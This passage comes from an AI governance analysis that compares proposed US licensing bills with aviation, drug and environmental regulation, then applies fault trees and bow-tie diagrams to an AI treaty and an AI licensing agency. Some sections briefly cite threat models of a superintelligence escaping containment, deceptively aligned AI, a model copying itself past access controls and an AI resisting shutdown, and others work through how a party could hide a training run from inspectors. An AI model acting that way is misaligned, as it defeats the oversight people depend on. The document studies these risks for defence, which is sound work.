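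The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known case of evaluators who depended on the applicant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. That year, Boeing also made MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, more powerful. Boeing did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment, and key FAA engineers did not know about the change. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and false readings contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A House committee later published a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

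Delegation is only part of the explanation, because FAA engineers could still have been reading an outdated description even if they had done all the work themselves. An AI agency therefore needs a rule about changes to models as well as independent evaluators. FRONTIER's July version requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, which is not the same as requiring the model to pass a review.

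*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) also provides experimental evidence that the evaluator's dependence matters. It studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories then cut their emissions. The researchers made all three changes together, so the experiment does not show which had the most effect.

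The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. But developers still pick their own verifiers, an arrangement that the Gujarat experiment removed. Having the regulator assign verifiers would be a small amendment. The bill also revokes a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This discourages leniency, though a verifier could protect itself by flagging everything. SAFE avoids the problem by using government evaluators. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, so developers may already be hiring their own auditors before Congress votes on any legislation.

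### Review, delay and default

The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write the main rules, and makes the same office license the verifiers and read the incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this office in one line of the definitions, with no budget and no special hiring powers. An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the existing federal office for testing AI, and allowed it to pay staff above the normal civil service scale.

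Staffing would matter more if developers needed approval before release. Commenting on another blueprint for regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. It also notes that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for private verifiers on the grounds that the necessary tests do not exist yet and somebody has to develop them fast. That supports having several groups work on tests, but it is a weaker reason to let developers choose among those groups.

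The same article concedes that nobody can say when a model has had enough testing. The test in FRONTIER's July version is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent reviewers could easily disagree about that. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues, 2024) counts the lack of agreed technical standards among the main obstacles to licensing AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) adds that the product is hard to define. Unlike a drug, a model can change after its trials, and other companies can build on it.

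Deadlines are the usual remedy for a slow agency, but they have their own risks. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data. Some laws also let a company proceed if the agency hasn't acted by the deadline. Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency acted. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data. In 2016, Congress changed the law to require the agency to reach a finding on each new chemical.

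FRONTIER's July version resembles the 1976 law, since release goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. MONITOR's approval requirement is closer to the 2016 law. A small staff would let unexamined models through under FRONTIER's version and delay good models under MONITOR's.

### Override, capture and waivers

In 2011 the FDA decided to allow sales of an emergency contraceptive without a prescription or age limit, but the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled it. A federal judge reversed her decision in 2013 and called it politically motivated. The case involved both a political override and the refusal of a safe product, and the court's correction came more than a year later.

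FRONTIER's July version could fail in the same way, because the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. It protects developers from arbitrary orders by requiring the Secretary to give reasons, inform Congress and justify the order at a hearing if the developer asks for one. But it offers much less protection against a Secretary who does not act on a verifier's warning. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If states cannot add their own rules either, one reluctant official can disable most of the system. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws made it harmful on balance. All three current proposals leave stronger state laws in force, which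 is the clearest improvement since the summer.

Capture and routine waivers often go together. The Minerals Management Service both supervised offshore drilling and collected the government's revenue from it. It exempted BP's plan for the Macondo well from detailed environmental review under a category meant for projects with little environmental effect, one of hundreds of such exemptions it granted each year in the Gulf of Mexico. The well blew out in April 2010, killing 11 people. A similar conflict is possible under all three AI proposals, because they put the regulator in a department whose main job is to promote American business.

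A legislature can also weaken reviews for everyone at once. On 3 December President Trump signed a law that shortens environmental reviews for energy projects and narrows the conditions that trigger a full review, according to News From The States' *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews* (2026).

Companies can influence the terms of a licence before the licensing agency exists. In October *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company then promised to revise it. This was lobbying rather than capture, and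 it became public early enough for critics to respond, whereas pressure on an agency's daily decisions is harder to see.

### Suspension

After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the fleet in March 2019, three days after the second crash and after many other countries had done so.

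Late suspension is also a control problem, but the wording of a law can make it more likely. Under FRONTIER's July version, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only on a new finding. These limits protect developers from indefinite bans based on weak evidence, but a dangerous model could return because an overworked office missed a deadline. SAFE would give the Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could halt a model but would have few of the new evaluations to help it decide when to do so.

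### When licensing does the harm

Critics of licensing argue that delay and protection for established companies are harms in themselves, even when the agency follows its procedure perfectly. Delay did harm in February 2020, when American laboratories needed the FDA's emergency authorisation to use coronavirus tests they had developed, while the government's own test was unreliable. The FDA relaxed the rule at the end of the month, after weeks in which the country could test very few people. Delaying an AI model that finds software flaws before attackers do could cause similar harm.

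Ball makes a version of the second argument when he warns that smaller firms may be unable to comply once a fixed threshold covers them. He proposes instead that government authorise private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse. Competition between certifiers could lower standards, and Ball's plan includes safeguards against this. FRONTIER's July version instead reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. That spares small competitors, but it would also spare a company that spent $12 billion on AI and had $4 billion in revenue, however dangerous its models.

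The argument for licensing is strongest for harms that nobody can undo or pay for. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, but a lawsuit cannot recover more than the developer owns, and it comes after people have died. For harms on that scale, some delay is worth accepting. The length of the delay depends largely on funding, since an agency reviewing about five developers could work quickly if Congress paid for enough staff. Entrenchment of incumbents is harder to fix, because any review costs a newcomer proportionally more, and exempting newcomers leaves their models unreviewed.

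## Fault trees for an AI treaty

Treaty (c) of the example regime has several overlapping checks, so one failure should not defeat it. Its designers need to know which combinations of failures would, and fault trees are a way to find them. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos and Vesely, 2002) describes the basic procedure, in which the analyst specifies an undesired state of the system and then looks for all the realistic ways it can occur.

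### Gates and cut sets

The analyst writes the unwanted event, called the top event, at the top of the page and its immediate causes underneath, joined by a gate. With an AND gate, the event above occurs only if all the causes below it occur. With an OR gate, any one of them is enough. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at basic events, which need no further explanation. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* also describes undeveloped events, whose causes are not examined because they lie outside the study or because there are no data. Most of the events treated as basic in a treaty's tree are actually undeveloped.

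The tree represents a formula in Boolean algebra, the arithmetic of true and false. Each basic event is a variable that equals 1 if the event has occurred and 0 otherwise. AND is multiplication and OR is addition, except that 1 + 1 = 1. Two more rules simplify the formula. A·A = A, because an event that appears twice in a tree is still one event. A + A·B = A, because if A is enough to cause something, A together with B is not a new way of causing it.

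With these rules the analyst can reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets. Each is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. A minimal cut set with one event is a single point of failure. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault tree analysis to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

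### The tree for the treaty

Suppose the top event is that a party completes a training run above the cap undetected. For this to happen, the inspectors must miss the run and the other means of detection must also fail.

- A party completes a run above the cap undetected (AND)
  - The run escapes inspection (OR)
    - S: the party uses smuggled chips
    - H: the party uses an old stock of chips that it never declared
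    - The party hides the run at a declared site (AND)
      - M: it misreports what the site's chips are doing
      - V: site inspection fails to notice
  - Nobody else exposes the run (AND)
    - I: intelligence services fail
    - W: whistleblowers fail

As a formula, with T for the top event, this is

T = (S + H + M·V)·I·W

and multiplying out the brackets gives

T = S·I·W + H·I·W + M·V·I·W.

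The minimal cut sets are therefore {S, I, W}, {H, I, W} and {M, V, I, W}. Of the 64 possible combinations of the six basic events, 13 cause the top event, and each of these contains at least one of the three sets. V is missing from the first two because inspectors visit only declared sites.

The treaty has no single point of failure, since the shortest cut sets contain three events. But its defences differ greatly in usefulness. Making I or W less likely would affect all three cut sets, while better inspection of declared sites would affect only one.

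| What works perfectly | Cut sets that remain |
|---|---|
| Site inspection | {S, I, W} and {H, I, W} |
| The register of chips, old and new | {M, V, I, W} |
| Intelligence | None |
| Whistleblowers | None |

No defence works perfectly, but the table shows the most an improvement could achieve. The result is awkward for diplomats because site inspection is what both sides can negotiate, staff and show to the public, while neither will want to discuss its spies.

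Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) arrive at a similar structure in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, though they don't draw a fault tree. They separate checks on declared uses of AI chips, which would catch M, from checks for undeclared data centres, which would catch S and H. They argue that a regime is about as strong as its weakest check, because a violator has to get past only one. They also find that whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence can each contribute to every check.

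### Smuggled, rented and forgotten chips

Suppose the treaty's cap were 10^26 operations. At about 40% of its peak speed, Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 50,000 of them would reach the cap in 58 days. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. A smuggler would therefore need only about 3% of that year's H100 shipments.

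American export controls, which aim to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, give some idea of how chips are diverted. Quartz (2026) reported on whether such companies had obtained processors, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia without the required licences. This route opened after the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce an earlier rule on worldwide chip sales. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. This makes S plausible but doesn't show how many chips have been diverted. A treaty could be harder to enforce than export controls, because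 a government might be doing the smuggling.

The November rule also covers a route that is missing from the tree. A party could avoid smuggling by renting computing time in a third country, where the treaty's inspectors have no access. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or certain other countries. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, which would need ten years for 10^26 operations. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so a customer cannot easily avoid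 it by splitting a run between sites. But the rule depends on what the exporter knows about the data centre's customers.

Adding R for rented chips abroad gives the treaty a fourth cut set, {R, I, W}. Analysts could not have found this missing set through the algebra, because a tree contains only the routes that somebody thought of. They should therefore compare their tree with the ways people already evade similar rules.

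An undeclared stock of old chips is hard to rule out because a new register starts after companies have already sold millions. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They concede that existing chips would be a challenge, though inspectors could perhaps verify the owners and locations of many of them afterwards. Regulators can also be reluctant to disturb chips that are already running. Holland & Knight (2026) describes American guidance that let "bona fide" data centre operators, a term it did not define, keep using their advanced chips until further notice. The problem may shrink a little over time because old chips wear out. They also use more electricity than new ones for the same run, which intelligence services might notice.

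### What inspectors, spies and staff can see

Misreporting at a declared site works only if inspection fails, but at present it probably would, because an inspector can count the chips in a building without learning what they are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judges that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. An analyst who accepts this should set V to 1 for now, which reduces {M, V, I, W} to {M, I, W} and leaves every route dependent on the same two defences.

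Baker and colleagues describe how inspection might be improved. A developer would declare its training runs confidentially, and computers that both sides trust would rerun random segments to check the declared results. Meters on the power supply would help show whether the chips had done more work than declared. Such measurements are imprecise. With a 10% margin of error at a site with 500,000 H100s, a party could hide the work of 50,000 of them, enough for the 58-day run.

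Whistleblower programmes would be quicker to set up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates them as highly feasible within a year, and suggests asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance. Many people know about a large training run. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But they say it is unclear how effective such programmes would be, partly because a state could confine a secret run to a small, closely watched group of vetted people.

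Harack and colleagues think that satellites and spying can reveal the broad shape of what another state is doing, such as its investments in chips or power supply, but cannot reliably reveal the details of its computations. Intelligence services are therefore more likely to find a hidden data centre than a misreported run at a known one, yet the tree uses the same letter, I, for both failures. If the analyst splits I into I₁, a failure to find a hidden site, and I₂, a failure to see through a false report, the cut sets become {S, I₁, W}, {H, I₁, W} and {M, V, I₂, W}. Better satellites may then no longer help with all three, so some of I's importance in the original tree came from its broad definition.

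I and W may fail together. The secrecy that stops employees from contacting a whistleblower programme can also stop them from talking to foreign spies. If one event C, such as close surveillance of everyone on the project, defeats both defences, the party needs only {S, C} or {H, C}. The tree shows this only if the analyst thinks of C and adds it.

### Earlier trees that include people and institutions

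Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used a fault tree for a system in which officials interpret warnings and leaders act on them. Their top event was a launch by the United States or Russia in response to a false alarm. They modelled both countries on the American procedure. A first signal leads to a Missile Display Conference. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm it, officials call a Threat Assessment Conference, and if they are confident of an attack, they call a Missile Attack Conference to brief the president. In the main branches, an AND gate joins a false alarm, its escalation to a Missile Attack Conference and a decision to launch. OR gates separate calm periods from crises, and ordinary false alarms from nuclear terrorism that resembles an attack by the other country.

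Barrett and colleagues added time to the tree by giving each type of false alarm an average yearly rate. The analyst adds the rates under an OR gate and multiplies a rate by the probability of each further condition under an AND gate. In a crisis, leaders might also act on a first alarm that is still unresolved. If officials take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−w/y). That is 37% if w equals y and 14% if w is twice y.

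The model's mean estimate was a 2% chance of such a war per year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Barrett and colleagues advise paying more attention to the ranges and trends than to specific values. The model is more informative for comparing remedies. Moving both countries' missile submarines farther from each other's coasts, which gives leaders more time, reduced the median from 0.9% to 0.3%. Moving only one country's submarines reduced it to 0.5%. The mean also falls by about half if leaders are assumed never to believe a false alarm in calm times.

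Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used no probabilities. Their model, ASI-PATH, concerns a superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than humans in all respects, which arises when an earlier AI repeatedly improves itself. For it to cause a global catastrophe, six conditions must all hold:

- such an AI is possible;
- somebody builds the first version;
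- containment fails;
- human attempts to make its goals safe fail;
- it does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it.

An AND gate joins the conditions, so preventing any one of them would prevent the outcome. Further down the tree, OR gates join the ways of building the first version, such as a new design or a simulation of a human brain.

Institutions appear in ASI-PATH as influences on events. Review boards that could stop risky projects have a separate arrow to each way of building the AI, because they may be better at stopping some than others. Barrett and Baum point out that a national board may be unable to review foreign projects and could overlook secret ones, but they don't model the board's failure as a separate event. The treaty's tree includes institutional failures as events V, I and W, so readers can see what happens when several institutions fail at once.

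ASI-PATH also has a gate marked "AND/OR?" for cases where the logic is uncertain. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into the first AI. If any one is sufficient, the AI is unsafe only when all four fail, which is an AND gate. If all four are necessary, a single failure makes the AI unsafe, which is an OR gate.

The original tree has an AND gate above I and W because it assumes that either a whistleblower or an intelligence service can expose a violation alone. But a government might refuse to accuse a rival on the word of one defector without confirmation from its own spies. If it needs both, the AND gate becomes an OR gate and the formula becomes T = (S + H + M·V)·(I + W). The tree then has six minimal cut sets, {S, I}, {S, W}, {H, I}, {H, W}, {M, V, I} and {M, V, W}, each with one event fewer than before. Requiring corroboration protects against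 false accusations, but it also means that a violation can go unexposed when either source fails.

### What the tree leaves out

Each event in a fault tree either happens or does not. The Hasso Plattner Institute (2013), quoting NASA's handbook in a course on dependable systems, notes that partial failures, such as a valve that opens only partway, are difficult to model. Partial detection is likely under a treaty. For example, a satellite picture might show an unexplained building next to a power station. Baker and colleagues suggest that states respond to ambiguous evidence in steps, from requesting clarification to demanding that the other side pause its computers, but a single event I cannot represent these steps.

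A standard tree also leaves out time. If an intelligence service discovers a 58-day training run 70 days after it began, it has found a violation, but too late to stop the run. Analysts can partly account for time, as Barrett and colleagues did with their decision times, and engineers have developed "dynamic" fault trees that include the order of events. Feedback is harder to include, because an event in a tree cannot be among its own causes. Suppose intelligence services find no violations for five years, so a legislature cuts their budget, and they become even less likely to find any. The tree would contain only I, with no path from the years without findings to weaker intelligence. Similarly, Barrett and colleagues treated the probability of a crisis as an external input, while acknowledging that American and Russian decisions could affect it.

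The analyst chooses the top event, and the tree leaves out anything that does not lead to it. The treaty's tree omits a run that is detected but not stopped. It also omits inspectors who steal trade secrets, so more intrusive inspection appears to have no downside. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks that new tools could make checks credible without exposing secrets, but an analyst would need a second tree to study the risk of theft. IEET makes a similar point about the nuclear model: moving submarines and lowering alert levels reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, but somebody should check their effect on deliberate war before recommending them. In ASI-PATH, Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. An analyst who disagreed would have to change the top event and remove the conditions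 about the AI's goals.

Some defences weaken so gradually that there is no event to put in the tree. The treaty's cap becomes outdated just as the threshold in law (a) does. Baker and colleagues also warn that automation could reduce the number of people who work on AI, and so the number of potential whistleblowers. If the staff needed for a large run fell by a fifth every year, a team of 300 would shrink to about 100 in five years. Because the whistleblower programme would not fail on any particular day, W could remain at 0 long after the programme had lost most of its value. Jackson and colleagues object more generally that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can specify failures in advance, an assumption that fits AI systems poorly. The treaty's parties could at least agree on a minimum number of people who must know about each large run and have access to a reporting channel, and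 redraw the tree if the actual number falls below that minimum.

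## Bow-tie diagrams and the independence of safeguards

A bow-tie diagram continues past the unwanted event, where a fault tree stops, which suits a regulator that has to plan for its own mistakes. The analyst puts the unwanted event, called the top event, in the middle of the page, with causes on the left and consequences on the right, and marks the barriers along each line. Barriers on the left should stop a cause from leading to the top event, and those on the right should prevent a consequence or at least reduce the damage.

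Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book*, trace the diagram's spread to the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire, which criticised the industry's understanding of its hazards. Companies then wrote their own rules for drawing bow-ties and mostly kept them private. The nearest thing to a common standard is *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), a book by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute, a professional body in London. Its rules on what counts as a barrier are the most useful for governance.

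### The tests for a barrier

CCPS and the Energy Institute define a barrier as something effective, independent and auditable. A preventive barrier is effective if it can stop the cause completely by itself when it works; effectiveness does not measure how often it works. A barrier on the right side of the diagram can count as effective even if it only reduces the harm. Two barriers on the same path are independent if nothing significant would weaken both at once. Manton and colleagues add that a barrier must be independent of the cause it is meant to stop. A barrier is auditable if somebody can check that it works.

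A barrier that has to respond to events must detect the problem, decide what to do and act, so a pressure sensor, a controller and a shut-off valve together count as one barrier. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018) describes a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 supposed barriers on the left and 32 on the right, and warns that such a diagram gives managers a false sense of security. Under the book's rules, a path from a cause usually has one to five barriers.

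Training, audits and maintenance rarely qualify as barriers, because they keep barriers working but don't stop an accident themselves. They go on side branches as degradation controls, which counteract degradation factors (anything that weakens a barrier) and don't have to pass the three tests. An operator's competence, for example, cannot stop a chemical reaction from running out of control, but it makes the operator's response more reliable.

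A cause must be enough to produce the top event if there are no barriers, and it cannot simply be a missing barrier. Manton and colleagues point out that failed brakes are harmless on a car parked in a garage, so the cause is driving fast. Similarly, "the agency is understaffed" is a degradation factor rather than a cause, because an understaffed agency does not release anything.

### A bow-tie for the licensing agency

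Take as the top event the public release of a model that agency (b) of the example regime would have refused if it had known what the model could do. The consequence is that attackers use the model to break into hospitals and power companies. There are three causes:

- The developer leaves its worst test results out of its application.
- The developer releases the model without applying.
- A thief copies the model's weights and publishes them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

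| Path | Barrier | Degradation factor | Degradation control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted results | Outside evaluator tests the model; agency refuses it if it fails | Developer supplies a weaker version for testing | Check that the tested and released versions match |
| Omitted results | Inspectors read the developer's test records; agency refuses the model | Inspectors cannot interpret the records | Training and better pay |
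| No application | Agency compares training notices with applications and orders a halt | Notices pile up unread | Publish the backlog |
| Theft | Automatic cut-off stops large transfers from the servers holding the weights | A manager switches it off for convenience | Require two people to approve |
| After release | Agency orders the developer to suspend access | The order expires before staff renew it | Set a review date well before expiry |
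| After release | Agency, developer and likely victims carry out a response plan | Nobody has rehearsed it | Regular drills |
| After release | Hospitals and power companies have hardened their systems by fixing known flaws | Old machines cannot take updates | Money to replace them |

Hardening has to happen in advance, but it belongs on the right side of the diagram because it does not prevent the release. Apart from hardening, the cut-off is the only barrier here that can work without a human decision at the time. Manton and colleagues rank barriers that rely entirely on people as usually the weakest, and a regulator has few others.

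Much of what governments list as safeguards would not count as barriers on a bow-tie diagram. A published safety policy stops nothing by itself, because someone has to notice that a model has crossed one of the policy's limits, decide to hold the model back and have the power to do it. A duty to report incidents covers only detection, and a power to suspend access covers only action. An incident report, an official who reads it and an enforceable order together make one barrier, although a legislature could easily count them as three. If the official's post is vacant, there is no barrier. A reporting duty is still worth having, since suspension would work badly without it, but it belongs on a side branch of the diagram.

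Plants also use bow-ties to decide when to stop work. CCPS and the Energy Institute describe a "manual of permitted operations", which lists the barriers that must be working before an activity can go ahead. An AI agency could likewise refuse to issue licences while it has no evaluator under contract. Developers would dislike the delay, but it would give them a reason to lobby for the agency's budget.

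Johnson and colleagues advise against scoring barriers, because scoring takes a lot of time and people can game it. They suggest marking each barrier's current condition in green, yellow or red, or in white if there is no data. White would probably be common on a diagram of real AI safeguards, since Ziosi and colleagues note that many controls on frontier AI lack evidence from sustained use.

### When the weights are public

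Koessler and Schuett's bow-tie about users who evade a company's usage limits includes suspending their accounts as one response. Suspension works because users send their requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can stop answering. Once the weights are public, people can run the model on other computers. The developer can take down its own copy but cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. Cloud companies might refuse to run the model, which would hinder a large operation more than a small one.

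Suspension is therefore missing from the theft path, because the top event there is the publication of the weights. The same is true if a developer chooses to publish them. The remaining safeguards are incident response and hardening, and the response plan is also weaker if its first step was to cut off access.

### Barriers that share a weakness

Suppose the agency has few specialists and asks the same outside evaluator for advice on applications, inspections and suspensions. The table lists what each barrier depends on.

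| Barrier | Same evaluator | Developer's data | Political backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's tests | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Inspection of test records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order to halt an unlicensed release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer cut-off | No | No | No |
| Suspension of access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident response | No | Yes | Partly |
| Hardening of targets | No | No | Partly |

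Five of these barriers stand between a developer's omission of its worst results and a successful attack: the evaluator's tests, inspection, suspension, incident response and hardening. The first three can fail together, so they count as roughly one barrier, which reduces the total to three. If the evaluator underestimates the model, the tests and the inspection both fail, and suspension comes late because the agency waits for the evaluator to admit its mistake. A government determined to see the model released could also disable all three. The total may be only two if the response plan relies on the developer's account of what happened. Inspection may also not be independent of the original omission, because a developer that hides results from its application may remove them from its records too.

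Another barrier that relied on the same evaluator would add little protection. A second evaluator with its own tests would add more, as would usage data from cloud companies. But Ziosi and colleagues report that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous outside evaluations, so two evaluators might well use the same methods and miss the same things.

The three columns don't cover every way safeguards can depend on each other. *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers* warns that an organisation's culture or management can link barriers that analysts normally consider independent. The transfer cut-off has "No" in every column, but a chief executive in a hurry could weaken both it and the company's testing. Safeguards can also weaken together gradually, without any single decision causing it.

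### Bow-ties already drawn for AI

Most published bow-ties for AI are short illustrations, and their creators did not claim they would pass these tests. Applying the tests to them is still useful because a legislature could make the same mistakes.

A common mistake is to count detection as prevention. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie whose top event is people losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. The causes include rapid self-improvement and deceptive alignment, in which an AI only appears to share its developers' aims. The preventive barriers are red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), limits on computing resources, and tools for interpreting the model's inner workings. Only the computing limits could stop anything by themselves, since red teaming and interpretability tools might reveal the problem but somebody would still have to act on it. The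 right side of the diagram lists international shutdown protocols, incident response and human oversight of the AI's actions. Human oversight is doubtful there, because people would already have lost control.

Koessler and Schuett's bow-tie for a model that copies itself has access controls on both sides. If the model got past them once, they may not stop it a second time.

Barriers can also be placed on the wrong side of a bow-tie diagram. In an example from *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), the top event is an AI providing information on making bioweapons, and the barriers shown after it are customer identity checks and output censoring. Both work before the information reaches anyone, so they belong on the left, and moving them there leaves the right side empty.

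*Embedding safety in ML development*, an early forum post, treats an AI's optimization and its influence as two threats, but argues that completely removing either one would be enough for safety. If so, neither can cause the top event alone, and under the process-safety rules they should be a single cause.

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, collected the largest set of AI bow-ties. They asked 35 IBM developers to draw one for a risk their team had tried to reduce in an AI agent, a system that can act by itself. The developers' controls included human oversight, limits on what the agent may do and checks on its output. But the developers had no reliable way to assess whether these controls worked, so they were not auditable in the process-safety sense. Many teams also relied on written instructions telling the agent what not to do, and one developer complained that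 such constraints "are not really constraints". All the interviews took place at one company, but if developers cannot check their own controls, a regulator will find it even harder to do so.

### What a survey of experts can show

With so little evidence from use, expert opinion is the main substitute. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (November 2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures that developers could take would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and threats to public safety such as biological weapons. Support was broad. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would work, 70% to 86% agreed that risk assessments before release would, and 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits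 before release would. At least 91% thought each measure technically feasible.

These percentages measure agreement among the experts, not how much a measure would reduce the risk. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. That was sensible for comparing ideas, but it means the answers only cover how strong a measure would be if it worked as designed, which Johnson and colleagues distinguish from its condition on a given day. The assumption also removes two of the shared weaknesses in the table above, since a competent regulator would presumably have good evaluators and enough political support to act. Almost two-thirds of the experts included independent audits among their ten preferred measures, but Uuk and colleagues didn't ask them which of the ten would fail together.

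The sample adds some doubt because only a quarter of the 303 people invited took part, and people from industry made up 17% of those invited but 8% of respondents.

The experts rated incident reporting highest, although it is not a barrier by itself. Input and output filtering, which can detect, decide and act, received 51% to 84%. The high rating for reporting may still be justified, because good reporting improves several barriers at once. Staged release, another of the 27 measures, could keep suspension possible for a time. The developer would first offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights later, if at all.

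### Preparing for the right-hand side

Few of the 27 measures mainly concern what happens after something has gone wrong, and none would make a hospital's computers more secure, because the survey covered only what developers can do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds the same imbalance in developers' safety policies, which concentrate on evaluations, release decisions and limits on use. Mengesha argues that even 99% reliable prevention is unlikely to contain every failure. If a regime had an independent 99% chance of stopping each of 100 dangerous models, the chance that at least one got through would be 63%.

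Mengesha attributes the neglect to incentives. A company that pays for standby capacity or slows its releases bears the cost, while the benefit is spread across society. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a published commitment limits their freedom. Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file their plans for specified scenarios. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and companies might forfeit a bond if they failed to act as promised. The registry would count as a degradation control for incident response under the process-safety tests. It would be useful mainly if the people named in the plans had the authority and equipment to carry them out.

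Mengesha argues from reasoning and comparisons with nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness, and gives no spending figures. The dependency table offers separate support, because the barriers before release depend heavily on the evaluator and the developer. A hospital that has fixed its software is safer regardless of which model the attacker uses or who misjudged it. An extra dollar may therefore buy more protection when spent on fixing hospital software than on another review by the same evaluator.

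That argument is strongest for cyberattacks, where defenders can fix the weakness in advance. It is much weaker for loss of control over a very capable AI, because nobody has shown that a shutdown protocol would work against a system able to resist it. Mengesha accepts that prevention should still receive most of the investment against existential risks, meaning those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A regulator should therefore set the balance separately for each consequence.

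## Putting probabilities on institutional failures

The treaty's fault tree shows which combinations of failures would let a party train above the cap undetected. To estimate how likely that is, an analyst has to put a probability on each basic event, such as a 20% chance that site inspection fails.

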